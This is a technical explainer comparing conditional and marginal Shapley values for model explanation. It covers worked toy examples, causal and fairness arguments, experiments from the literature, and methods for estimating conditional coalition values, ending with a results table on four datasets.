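Janzing and colleagues use a small model to show how far the conditional and marginal definitions can differ. The model takes two binary features and returns the first, so f(x) = x₁. The second feature is an exact copy of the first, and the cases are split evenly between (1,1) and (0,0). Real datasets can also contain copies, such as the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a model might use only the Celsius column.

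The average prediction is 1/2 and the prediction for the case (1,1) is 1, so there is 1/2 to divide between the two features. If we know only that feature 2 is 1, then feature 1 must also be 1, so the conditional expected output is 1. Under the marginal definition, we set feature 2 to 1 but still draw feature 1 from all cases, so the expected output stays at 1/2.

| | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
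| v(none) | 0 | 0 |
| v(feature 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| v(feature 2) | 1/2 | 0 |
| v(both) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value of feature 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value of feature 2 | 1/4 | 0 |

The conditional definition gives half the credit to a feature that appears nowhere in the model's formula.

An ignored feature can receive credit without being an exact copy of a used one. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* shows this with the formula for two correlated features. Suppose a model returns one Gaussian feature and ignores another, both with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The ignored feature then gets credit equal to 0.4 times its own value. If the used feature is 0 and the ignored one is 1, the prediction equals the average, yet the ignored feature gets 0.4 and the used one gets −0.4.

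### A dummy in the model or in the game

Shapley's dummy property gives no credit to a player who adds nothing to any coalition. The property applies to the game rather than the model, so a feature that the model ignores can still receive credit. In the conditional game, the copied feature, feature 2, adds 1/2 to the empty coalition, so it is not a dummy. It adds nothing once we know feature 1, and averaging over the two orders gives it a credit of 1/4.

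Gevaert and Saeys formally distinguish features that add nothing to any coalition from features that the model ignores. Conditional and marginal Shapley values both give zero to a feature that adds nothing to any coalition, but only marginal values guarantee zero for every feature that the model ignores. If the model ignores a feature, its output is the same whether we fix that feature or draw it at random, so the feature adds nothing to any marginal coalition.

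*The many Shapley values for model explanation* argues that the dummy property should apply to the model, because that is the function people want to understand. In one of its examples, the model returns y² and ignores x. In almost all cases, x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, but in very rare cases both are 5. The prediction for such a case is 25, about 22.5 above average. Either x = 5 or y = 5 is enough to identify the case, so each feature gets about 11.25 in credit.

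The paper also reports a real example, a linear model of diabetes progression in 442 patients. The fitted model uses only three of the ten features, but all seven unused ones get nonzero conditional values. Sparse data may account for part of this, because the calculation averaged over patients with matching values, and few patients matched.

### Inputs as causes

Janzing and colleagues treat a model's inputs as causes of its output. On this view, a feature deserves credit only for how the output responds when someone changes that input. They distinguish the real features of an object from the values entered into the model. At the ice-cream stall, anyone could enter "sunny" on a dull day. This would change the prediction without warming the air or altering the entry for warmth.

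In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(X_S = x_S) means that someone sets the features in S to these values instead of merely observing them. The other inputs keep their usual joint distribution, so

E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_U)]

The right side is the marginal coalition value before we subtract the average prediction. At the stall, it is 30 for sunshine, while its conditional counterpart is 36. Janzing and colleagues attribute the extra 6 to warmth and argue that sunshine should get no credit for it. Their argument requires only that the entries determine the output, so we don't need to know what causes the weather.

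Lundberg and Lee defined the value of a subset of features by a conditional expectation, but computed a marginal expectation as a shortcut. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020) conclude that the shortcut was right and the definition was wrong. They wrote partly to discourage others from replacing the shortcut with better estimates of the conditional expectation, as Aas and colleagues had done.

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) also objects that conditioning treats correlation as causation. With two features, the conditional Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can be learned. Each order gives the credit that would be right if the feature learned first caused the other. The paper concludes that nobody should use conditioning when features are correlated.

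The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion follows only if we read a coalition value as a causal effect. A commuter who sees a neighbour's umbrella can expect a slower bus without believing that umbrellas slow buses, because the umbrella suggests rain.

The marginal values describe a change in the data entry, so they aren't effects in the real world either, even though many papers call them interventional. If someone could make the sun come out over the stall, the air would probably warm up too, and the prediction would rise for both reasons. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) notes that a true interventional value depends on the causal relations among the features and equals the marginal one only under certain conditions.

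### Impossible inputs

To compute the marginal value of feature 1 in the copied example, we must run the model on (1,0), which never occurs. This is harmless for a formula as simple as x₁. A neural network also returns a number for such an input, but its training data contained no similar inputs, so the number may not be sensible. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, which favours the marginal definition, gives the example of a person under 16 with a driving licence. It describes such inputs as a practical problem that better data or models can at least partly solve.

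Aas and colleagues warn that ignoring dependence between features can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. By "wrong" they mean far from the conditional values, so they assume that the conditional definition is correct.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) make a stronger case in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. The data manifold is the part of feature space where real cases lie. Marginal averaging creates inputs outside it by splicing cases together, for example by keeping some pixels of one handwritten digit and filling in the rest from others. Frye and colleagues object that we then evaluate the model where it is "untrained and potentially wildly misbehaved".

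Frye and colleagues tested the problem on 10,000 artificial cases with 20 features each. In ordinary cases, all 20 features are noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% of cases that are outliers, the first five features read the opposite value. An isolation forest, a standard method for detecting outliers, identified every case correctly. They explained its output for the outliers and counted an explanation as wrong unless the first five features got the five largest Shapley values.

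A quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong with the least noise, and two-thirds were wrong with the most. The conditional explanations had a much lower error rate at every noise level. Splicing caused the difference. Poor estimates can't explain it, because Frye and colleagues sampled directly from the true distribution. Suppose we keep only some of an outlier's other 15 features and fill in the rest from an ordinary case with the opposite hidden value. The kept features disagree with the filled-in ones, so the result can look like an outlier even though it contains none of the five readings that made the original case unusual.

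The experiment shows that splicing can hide why a case is unusual. But it tests the explanations against how the case differs from the rest of the data, and a supporter of the marginal definition could reply that the model does return those outputs for spliced inputs.

Frye and colleagues also averaged Shapley values over a dataset to measure how much each feature contributes to a model's accuracy. They did this for a neural network that classifies abalone, a kind of shellfish, as young or old, using features that include four weights and three lengths that are closely correlated. One feature got a large negative marginal score, as if the model would do better without it. The conditional scores were very different.

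### Models that agree on all possible data

In the copied example, a model that returns x₂ makes the same prediction as one that returns x₁ for every case that can occur. So do many others:

| Model | Conditional shares | Marginal shares |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 0 |
| x₂ | 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 1/2 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| 2x₁ − x₂ | 1/4, 1/4 | 1, −1/2 |

Conditional values average the model's output only over possible cases, so models with the same outputs on all of those cases get the same values. The marginal values also depend on (1,0) and (0,1), where the four models' outputs differ. No test on real data could distinguish these models, but the marginal shares can be any two numbers that add up to 1/2.

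Real models rarely agree exactly. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that similar predictions are enough to guarantee similar conditional explanations. For two models f and g,

E[ Σ_i (φ_i(f) − φ_i(g))² ] ≤ E[ (f(X) − g(X))² ]

where φ_i(f) is feature i's conditional Shapley value under f. If the two models' predictions typically differ by 0.01, a feature's Shapley values typically differ by no more than 0.01.

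This follows from the variance results above. Conditional values are linear in the model, so the difference between the two explanations is the explanation of the difference h = f − g. A Shapley value is a weighted average of incremental contributions, so its square is at most the same weighted average of their squares. Averaged over all cases, a squared incremental contribution equals the increase in explained variance from adding the feature to the coalition. The weighted average of these increases is the feature's Shapley effect, and the Shapley effects add up to the variance of h, which can't exceed the average of h².

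Models that make nearly the same predictions can have very different marginal values unless they also agree on spliced inputs. Miroshnikov and colleagues give an example with two almost identical features, x₁ and x₂, and an independent third, x₃. The model is (1 + α)x₁ + (1 − α)x₂ + x₃, where α can be any number from 0 to 1, and its predictions are nearly the same for every α. If x₁ and x₂ are both 1, their conditional shares are both close to 1 for every α, but their marginal shares go from 1 and 1 at α = 0 to 2 and 0 at α = 1.

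This matters because companies retrain their models. US law requires lenders such as Discover, where Miroshnikov and colleagues work, to tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision. After retraining, the reasons computed with the marginal function could change even for an applicant whose predicted risk had not. If the features are near copies, which one the model uses may depend on little more than noise in the training data. The new model's use of different inputs may then not justify giving the applicant different reasons.

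Frye and colleagues point out that a developer could also use this property to hide bias. If an applicant's other features reveal the applicant's sex, the developer can replace the sex entry in the model with a reconstruction from those features. The predictions stay the same, but the marginal value of sex becomes zero.

To test this, they trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people. The overall marginal importance of sex fell to zero, while its conditional importance stayed similar.

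*The many Shapley values for model explanation* raises the opposite concern about fairness. If a rule forbids a model from using a feature and the model doesn't use it, a nonzero conditional value for that feature could wrongly suggest a violation.

I think these two worries concern different rules.

 

A ban on using a feature concerns the model's formula, and marginal values give zero to any feature the formula leaves out. A rule against unequal results concerns the predictions, and the conditional value of sex alone is the average prediction for people of the individual's sex minus the overall average. Anyone with the predictions can calculate that difference without Shapley values.

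### Experiments on real data

Chen and colleagues describe marginal values as "true to the model" and conditional values as "true to the data". They argue that the right choice depends on the application, and illustrate this with three datasets.

The first example uses data on 25,535 people from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, a US health survey. A linear model uses age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. Body mass index is in the data but not in the model. Its marginal value is zero, but it gets conditional credit because it is correlated with features the model uses.

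Including body mass index in the explanation also lowered the relative importance of the other features. Conditional shares therefore depend on which unused features we list. In the copied example, eight more unused copies would cut the share of the feature that the model uses from 1/4 to 1/20, although the coalition value of that feature alone would still be 1/2. This dependence seems a more serious problem than the nonzero credit, because an analyst could make any feature look unimportant by adding copies of it.

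For the second dataset, from the loan website LendingClub, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal or conditional Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. However, the log-odds in a logistic regression are linear in the features, so setting a feature to its average removes exactly its marginal Shapley value, and the marginal ranking was almost bound to do better. The test also changes one feature at a time, while an applicant who pays off a loan may change several at once.

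The third experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response by summing their activity and adding noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero and tends to keep only one or a few of a group of correlated features. Ranking genes by conditional importance found more of the 40 genes than ranking them by marginal importance, at every position in the list.

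They weakened this result by replacing the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated features. Marginal values then found more of the true genes than they had with the lasso, and did about as well as conditional values applied to the lasso. In the copied example, this is like replacing x₁ with (x₁ + x₂)/2, whose marginal shares are also 1/4 each. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, compared with six hours for the conditional calculation, so changing the model may be an easier way to find genes than changing the explanation.

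Frye and colleagues compared conditional and marginal Shapley values with values obtained by retraining. They trained a random forest on ten yes-or-no features, mostly about other drugs, to predict whether people had taken LSD. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and calculated Shapley values from the forests' accuracy. These values agreed with the original forest's conditional values but not with its marginal ones. The theory predicts this for a good model, and the result supports using conditional values to find out which features carry information about the outcome.

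Janzing and colleagues ran simulations that seem to favour the marginal definition. They generated linear models with three or ten Gaussian features, some with zero weight, and explained a random case in each of 1,000 runs. They also used smartphone motion data with 10,299 rows and 561 features. In each run they picked four features at random and fitted a linear model to predict one from the other three. The marginal values had much smaller errors throughout.

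However, they measured error as the distance from α_j(x_j − E[X_j]), where α_j is the feature's weight. For a linear model this is the marginal Shapley value, so the marginal method could be wrong only through sampling error, while even exact conditional values would have counted as errors whenever they differed from marginal ones. The simulations show how much the two definitions differ, but they can't be used to decide which is right. The same is true of the simulation in which Aas and colleagues measured errors from the true conditional values.

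### Compromise definitions

Yeh, Lee and colleagues argue in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) that both definitions give too much influence to rare or impossible inputs. Conditional values ignore impossible inputs but can depend heavily on rare ones. Suppose a feature value occurs in one case in 10,000, and someone raises the model's output by 100 in those cases only. The average prediction rises by 0.01, but for those cases the value of that feature alone rises by almost 100. Miroshnikov and colleagues' guarantee allows this because it applies to an average over all cases.

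Yeh and colleagues propose Joint Baseline Shapley, which fills in the unknown features from a fixed baseline case x′ and multiplies the output by the probability (or density) of the resulting input:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_U) × p(x_S, x′_U)

They prove that this is the only rule that satisfies a list of axioms, including one that limits the influence of improbable inputs. Their dummy axiom applies only if neither the model nor the probability distribution depends on the feature.

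The drawback is that the shares no longer add up to the prediction minus the average. At the ice-cream stall, with a dull, cold hour as the baseline, the total for a sunny, warm hour is 40 × 0.4 = 16. For a sunny, cold hour it is 20 × 0.1 = 2. The prediction is half as large, but the total is an eighth as large because the weather is less common. This makes the method a poor choice for explaining unusual cases, which are often the ones people ask about.

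Yeh and colleagues compared marginal, conditional and Joint Baseline Shapley values on a census income model with a deliberate bias related to sex. They altered the model's behaviour on improbable inputs while keeping over 99% of its test predictions. The importance of sex became negative under the marginal definition, fell by more than half under two estimates of the conditional one, and fell only slightly under Joint Baseline Shapley. For one of the conditional estimates, they altered the network that estimates the coalition values instead of the income model. Since the predictions barely changed, estimation error probably accounts for much of the fall in the conditional values.

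*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes another compromise, ManifoldShap. It sets the known features by intervention, as the marginal definition does, but averages only over inputs inside a chosen region where data are reasonably common. At the stall, if the region includes all four kinds of weather, the results match the marginal ones, and sunshine alone gives an expected output of 30. If the user excludes the two less common kinds, sunshine alone gives 40. The results can therefore depend a good deal on which region the user chooses.

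Other variants use causal knowledge. Asymmetric Shapley values average only over orders in which we learn causes before their effects, as van de Wiel and colleagues did with genes and disease. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that a cause then gets no credit for what it adds in combination with its effects. In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, they instead give credit to the causal links between features. All these methods need a causal diagram, which the data alone usually can't supply.

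For the model x₁ and the case (1,1), the proposals divide the credit as follows:

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Marginal | 1/2 | 0 |
| Joint Baseline Shapley, baseline (0,0) | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| ManifoldShap, possible inputs only | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Asymmetric, feature 1 causes feature 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Asymmetric, feature 2 causes feature 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Two of the compromises give the ignored feature, feature 2, as much credit as conditioning does. If feature 2 is the cause, the asymmetric method gives it all the credit and gives none to the only feature that the model uses.

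Miroshnikov and colleagues avoid the problem by grouping dependent features and treating each group as one player. If the groups are independent, the conditional and marginal values are equal. In the copied example, the pair gets 1/2 under both definitions. Grouping also reduces the number of coalitions. But real groups are seldom completely independent, and some users will still want to know which feature in a group matters.

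### Positions since 2024

Researchers still disagree about conditioning. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* rejects it outright, while Jullum and colleagues (2025) write that marginal values are known to mislead when features are highly dependent. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* links the popularity of the marginal definition partly to its causal interpretation.

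Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, mainly use the conditional definition to explain systems that learn by trial and error, but their framework works with either definition. Following another group, they describe conditional values as showing a model's dependence on the information in a feature "rather than its algebraic dependence".

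Several recent papers hold that the two definitions measure different things. According to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, marginal values show how the prediction would change if we forced a feature to a different value, and conditional values show how the expected prediction changes when we observe the feature. It recommends that authors always state which one they report. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), which explains predictions of students' performance, also finds no single correct answer, and adds that neither definition assumes independent features, contrary to a common description. This is right for the marginal definition as long as nobody presents its values as estimates of the conditional ones.

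The view that there are two questions seems correct, and much of the disagreement comes from the word "credit". In the copied example, the conditional value of feature 2 alone is 1/2. This is true as a statement about information, because anyone who learns that feature 2 is 1 should raise the expected output from 1/2 to 1. It misleads only readers who take it to mean that changing feature 2 would change the output.

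Someone without access to the model cannot choose marginal values, because they require the model's output for spliced inputs. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method for estimating Shapley values in this situation, using a table of cases and the model's predictions for them.

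## How are conditional coalition values estimated from data?

At the ice-cream stall, we know how often each kind of weather occurs, so we can calculate every coalition value exactly. With real data, we have only a sample of past cases. The full coalition's value is the prediction itself, and the empty coalition's value is the average prediction. That leaves up to 2^n − 2 values to estimate for each prediction. Each of these coalitions has its own conditional distribution, so ten features can require 1,022 distributions.

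If every feature has only a few possible values, we can average the model's outputs over the recorded cases that match the explained case on the coalition's features. From 2,000 recorded hours at the stall, we would average over the roughly 1,000 sunny ones. But ten features with five possible values each have almost ten million combinations, so a coalition of several features may match no recorded case. Exact matches are even rarer with continuous features. If the explained case is in the data and nobody else has exactly the same income, its only match is itself. The average then equals the model's prediction for that case, so income alone seems to account for the whole prediction, whether or not the model uses income.

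*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* divides the methods into two groups. Monte Carlo methods estimate how the unknown features are distributed, draw values for them, and average the model's outputs. Regression methods learn to predict the model's output directly from the known features, without estimating the distribution.

### Drawing the unknown features

If u_1 to u_K are K draws of the unknown features, given the known ones, the Monte Carlo estimate is

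m(S) ≈ (1/K) × Σ_k f(x_S, u_k)

Suppose we know only that it is sunny. The model's output is 40 in 80% of sunny hours and 20 in the rest, so its standard deviation is 8. With 250 draws, the typical error in the estimate of m({1}) is 8 divided by the square root of 250, or about 0.5. With 1,000 draws, it is about 0.25.

More draws reduce this noise, but they can't correct for a wrong distribution. Lundberg and Lee's shortcut draws the unknown features from random training cases, so more draws won't move the estimate for sunshine from 30 to 36. Aas and colleagues changed only this step of Kernel SHAP, replacing it with several ways of estimating the conditional distribution.

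The simplest is to assume that the features follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution. We estimate the means μ and the covariance matrix Σ once, from the training data. For any coalition, the unknown features then also have a normal distribution. Its mean is the formula given earlier for correlated features, and its covariance matrix is

Σ_UU − Σ_US Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SU

This matrix doesn't depend on the known values, so we can calculate it once per coalition and reuse it for every prediction. For two features with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the second feature given the first is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If the first feature is 1, we draw the second from a normal distribution with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6. The spread matters when the model is nonlinear. If the model squares the second feature, the correct value of m({1}) is 0.8² + 0.36 = 1, whereas running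 the model once at the mean gives 0.64.

Incomes and bank balances are usually skewed, and a normal distribution fitted to incomes can produce negative ones. A Gaussian copula avoids this. A copula is the part of a joint distribution that describes how the features depend on each other, separately from how each is distributed on its own. The method has three steps:

1. Find the share of training cases at or below each value, and replace the value with the point on a standard normal distribution that has the same share below it.
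2. Treat the converted features as jointly normal, and draw the unknown ones given the known ones.
3. Convert each draw back to a share, and then to the value with that share below it in the original data.

In symbols, the first step is V_j = Φ⁻¹(F_j(X_j)) and the last is X_j = F_j⁻¹(Φ(V_j)), where F_j(x) is the share of training values of feature j at or below x, and Φ is the corresponding function for the standard normal distribution. Suppose an applicant's income is higher than 84% of incomes in the data, so it converts to about 1. If converted income and converted savings have a correlation of 0.8, we draw the converted savings from a normal distribution with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6. If we draw 0.5, the simulated applicant has more savings than about 69% of people in the data, since Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69.

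Every simulated value then occurs somewhere in the data, although the combinations may still be unrealistic.

### Weighting similar cases

The empirical method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It averages over real training cases, with more weight on those that resemble the explained case in the known features. The distance between the explained case x and training case x^i is

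D_i = √[ (x_S − x_S^i)ᵀ Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − x_S^i) / |S| ]

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures differences in standard deviations and allows for correlation. Dividing by |S| keeps distances comparable between small and large coalitions. The distance determines the weight, and the weights determine the estimate:

w_i = exp(−D_i² / (2σ²))

m(S) ≈ Σ_i w_i f(x_S, x_U^i) / Σ_i w_i

Each run of the model combines the explained case's known values with a training case's values for the other features. To save time, the sums include only the cases with the largest weights, just enough to make up, say, 90% of the total weight.

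The bandwidth σ controls how similar a case has to be to get much weight. At the stall, sunshine has a standard deviation of 0.5, so every dull hour is a distance of 2 from a sunny one. With σ = 0.1, dull hours get almost no weight and the estimate for sunshine is the correct 36. With σ = 1, each dull hour has a weight of 0.14 and the estimate is 34.6. As σ grows, the weights become more equal and the estimate approaches 30, the marginal value.

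A small σ therefore keeps the bias low but leaves fewer cases to average, and this problem gets worse as coalitions grow. Suppose 2,000 training cases have independent normal features, and the explained case has the average value for each. A perfect match has a weight of 1. With σ = 0.1, the weights of all 2,000 cases add up to about 199 for a coalition of one feature, 10 for three features and 1 for five.

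Aas and colleagues either fix σ at 0.1 or choose it with a corrected version of Akaike's information criterion, a standard way of balancing fit against complexity. The best σ is the one that minimises

ln(τ²) + (1 + t/N) / (1 − (t + 2)/N)

Here N is the number of training cases. To get τ², we set the known features to x_S in every training case, predict each case's output by the weighted average, and take the mean squared error. The number t adds up the share of the weight that each case has in its own average. If σ is tiny, each case predicts itself perfectly, but t is then close to N and the penalty rules this choice out. (The published formula divides t + 2 by 2 instead of N, evidently a misprint.)

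Repeating this search for every coalition and prediction is slow, so Aas and colleagues also tried using one σ for all coalitions of the same size. This worked about as well in tests with three features.

They found that the empirical method works very well when few features are known, while the Gaussian and copula methods do better when many are. They therefore combined them, using the empirical method for coalitions of up to three features and the Gaussian or copula method for larger ones. With ten features, the combined method uses the empirical estimate for 175 coalitions and the Gaussian or copula estimate for 847. They chose the cutoff of three by an ad hoc procedure, so it may not suit other datasets.

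### A test with ten skewed features

Measuring accuracy requires data for which the true answer is known. Aas and colleagues simulated ten features from a skewed, heavy-tailed distribution chosen to resemble their bank data. The outcome was a sum of step functions of nine features, plus noise, and the tenth had no effect. They trained boosted decision trees on 2,000 cases, explained 100 new predictions, and repeated this ten times. Since they knew the distribution, they could calculate the conditional Shapley values to high accuracy by simulation.

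| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Independence | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Empirical, σ = 0.1 | 0.307 |
| Empirical and copula combined | 0.236 |
| Empirical and Gaussian combined | 0.199 |

The best method had about a sixth of the error of the independence method, which draws unknown features from random training cases. The experiment defines the conditional values as the truth, so the independence method's error of 1.182 mostly measures how far apart the conditional and marginal Shapley values are. The experiment still shows which methods come closest to the conditional values, and that the differences between methods are large.

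The copula method had a larger error than the plain Gaussian one, even though the features were skewed. Getting each feature's own distribution right apparently doesn't help much if the assumed dependence between features is wrong.

Which method works best also depends on the data. In tests with three features, the Gaussian method was generally best when the features were Gaussian. When the features formed two clusters, the empirical methods were best, especially when the clusters were far apart. The likely reason is that the Gaussian method fits a single normal distribution, which puts much of its probability in the empty space between the clusters.

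### Why TreeSHAP misses the conditional expectation

This test uses the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP, which is meant to estimate conditional values without modeling the feature distribution separately. Each split in a decision tree depends on one feature. If that feature is known, the algorithm follows the branch that fits the explained case. If it is unknown, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it.

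Jullum and colleagues say the results are often severely biased. The stall example shows how this happens. Suppose the model is a tree that splits first on sunshine and then on warmth. If we know only that it is sunny, we follow the sunny branch, where 80% of the training cases were warm. The expected output is therefore 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 20 = 36, which is correct.

Now suppose we know only that it is warm. The tree splits first on sunshine, which is unknown. Half of all training cases went each way, so each branch gets a weight of one half. Taking the warm side in each gives 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25. The correct value is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34, because 80% of warm hours are sunny. The weights at the first split can't reflect this, since the tree splits on warmth only further down.

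A tree that splits on warmth first can make exactly the same predictions, but its errors are reversed:

| Method | m(sunny) | m(warm) | Share of sunshine | Share of warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 36 | 34 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| Marginal | 30 | 25 | 13 | 8 |
| TreeSHAP, sunshine first | 36 | 25 | 16 | 5 |
| TreeSHAP, warmth first | 30 | 34 | 8.5 | 12.5 |

In this example, each coalition value is either the conditional or the marginal one, depending on the order of the splits. The Shapley values mix the two and fall outside the range of both definitions. Even the features' order of importance depends on the structure of the tree, which has no effect on the predictions.

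A boosted model sums many trees, and a tree that never splits on a known feature can't use the information in that feature. If every tree has only one split, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives exactly the marginal values. The simulated outcome above was a sum of single-feature functions, which may help explain why TreeSHAP's error was almost the same as the independence method's. With ten Gaussian features, TreeSHAP was slightly better than the independence method when dependence was weak or moderate, and worse when it was strong.

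### Vine copulas and autoencoders

A Gaussian copula treats high and low values symmetrically and makes it unlikely that several features are extreme at once. *Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas* (Aas, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) shows these assumptions failing on abalone data. Abalones with very light shells are almost always very small, but for a very light shell the Gaussian copula produced lengths and weights far outside the range of the data.

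They replace the single copula with a vine, which builds the joint distribution from copulas for two features at a time. Ten features require 45 of these pairs, and each pair can have a different form of dependence. One way to use the vine is to draw the unknown features from it. The other, called the ratio method, gives each training case the weight

w_i = c(u_U^i, u_S) / c(u_U^i)

and takes a weighted average as in the empirical method. Here c is the estimated density of the copula and u holds the features after conversion to shares between 0 and 1. The weight is high if the training case's values for the unknown features often occur together with the known ones. At the stall, the same idea gives warm hours a weight of 0.8, the share of them that are sunny, and cold hours a weight of 0.2. Half of all hours are warm, so the weighted average of 40 and 20 is 36.

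A vine arranges the features in an order, and each order makes the values of only some coalitions easy to calculate. Aas, Nagler and colleagues search random orders for a small set that covers every coalition. For the ratio method, this reduces the number of vines by about 87.5%, from about 2^n to about 2^(n−3), but the number still grows exponentially.

The simulation test used ten features with skewed distributions. With 10,000 training cases, the most flexible version of the ratio method had about 20% of the error of the best earlier method when dependence between features was strong, and about 50% when it was weak. With only 100 training cases and weak dependence, some of the earlier methods did better. The ratio method took around ten times as long as the Gaussian copula, and drawing from the vine took up to 100 times as long.

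Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2022), in *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models*, train one set of neural networks for all coalitions instead of fitting a model for each. A variational autoencoder compresses each case into probability distributions over a few hidden variables and learns to reconstruct the case from them. They use a version called VAEAC, which learns to fill in randomly hidden features from the rest. To estimate a coalition value, we give the trained networks the known features and have them generate the others many times.

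VAEAC accepts both numerical features and categorical ones, such as sex or occupation, and can be trained on cases with missing values. The empirical and Gaussian methods accept only numbers, so users must first convert categorical features, for example by making a separate yes-or-no feature for each category. Another method that accepts both types fits a decision tree for each coalition. The tree uses the known features to sort training cases into groups with similar unknown features, and the method draws values for the unknown features from the group containing the explained case.

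### Regression on the known features

As shown earlier, m(S) has the lowest average squared error of any guess that uses only the features in S. We can therefore estimate m(S) by training a regression to predict the model's output from those features, minimising squared error, and taking its output for the explained case. At the stall, we would record the model's prediction for each past hour and regress those predictions on sunshine.

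The regression targets are the model's predictions, not actual sales, so chance variation in sales doesn't affect them. Regression also runs the model only on real training cases, once each, while the sampling methods run it on constructed cases, which may be unrealistic if the estimated distribution is poor.

One option is to train a separate regression for each coalition, as Aanes does with linear ones. This allows any type of regression, but the number of regressions grows exponentially. The alternative is to train a single one for all coalitions, which needs an input of fixed length. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* sets each unknown feature to zero and adds a flag for every feature to show whether it is unknown. A sunny, warm hour at the stall becomes two training rows:

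| Sunny | Warm | Sunny unknown | Warm unknown | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 40 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 40 |

Without the flags, the first row would look the same as the row for a sunny, cold hour. The drawback is the table's size, since a thousand training cases become 254,000 rows with eight features and more than 65 million with 16.

Neural networks can be trained without building this table, by hiding a random set of features each time a case is used. In 2023, Richman and Wüthrich trained a single network this way to estimate the expected predictions of their French car insurance model for any set of known features. Frye and colleagues had used a similar network in 2020, which marked unknown features with a value that never occurs in the data and had no flags. *A Comparative Study* added flags and trained on each random coalition together with its complement, which gave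 better estimates in most of its tests.

### Speed

The study also measured how long it took to explain 250 predictions from a generalised additive model, which adds up smooth curves, with eight features. With 250 draws per coalition, the sampling methods generally had to run the model almost 16 million times. Those runs alone took about 35 minutes, compared with roughly 3 seconds for a linear model.

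| Method | Training | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | under 0.1 seconds | 37 minutes |
| VAEAC | 56 seconds | 39 minutes |
| Separate regressions, projection pursuit | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Separate regressions, random forest | 59 minutes | 59 minutes |
| One neural network, with flags | 7.5 hours | 7.5 hours |

Projection pursuit regression adds up smooth curves, each applied to a weighted sum of the features. Once trained, these regressions explained all 250 predictions in about half a second. The Gaussian method took about 9 seconds per prediction, over 4,000 times as long. A bank that must explain every decision immediately can train the regressions while it develops the model. Most of the neural network's time went on trying different settings. By the study's estimate, fixed settings would make it about nine times faster, with some loss of accuracy.

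### Tabular foundation models

Training a separate neural network for every coalition used to be impractically slow. A tabular foundation model removes the training step. TabPFN, the best known, is a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. It takes a table of cases with known outcomes and predicts the outcomes of new cases. Its weights don't change, just as a chatbot's weights don't change when it follows examples in a prompt.

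*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* applies this to coalition values by giving TabPFN, for each coalition, only the columns for the known features, with the explained model's predictions as the outcomes. The paper compares this approach with earlier methods on the same four real datasets as *A Comparative Study*, which cover the ages of abalones, the progression of diabetes, the quality of red wines and the incomes of American adults. One of the datasets has two versions.

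Nobody knows the true Shapley values for these datasets, so both papers score a method by the average squared difference between its estimates of m(S) and the full predictions. A lower score is better, but even the exact values of m(S) would not score zero, because a subset of the features seldom determines the full prediction.

| Method | Abalone, 7 features | Abalone, 8 features | Diabetes, 10 features | Wine, 11 features | Incomes, 14 features |
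|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 8.679 | 9.144 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Gaussian | 1.349 | – | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| VAEAC | 1.182 | 1.180 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Projection pursuit | 1.169 | 1.185 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
| Random forest | 1.239 | 1.259 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| CatBoost | 1.190 | 1.213 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.026 |
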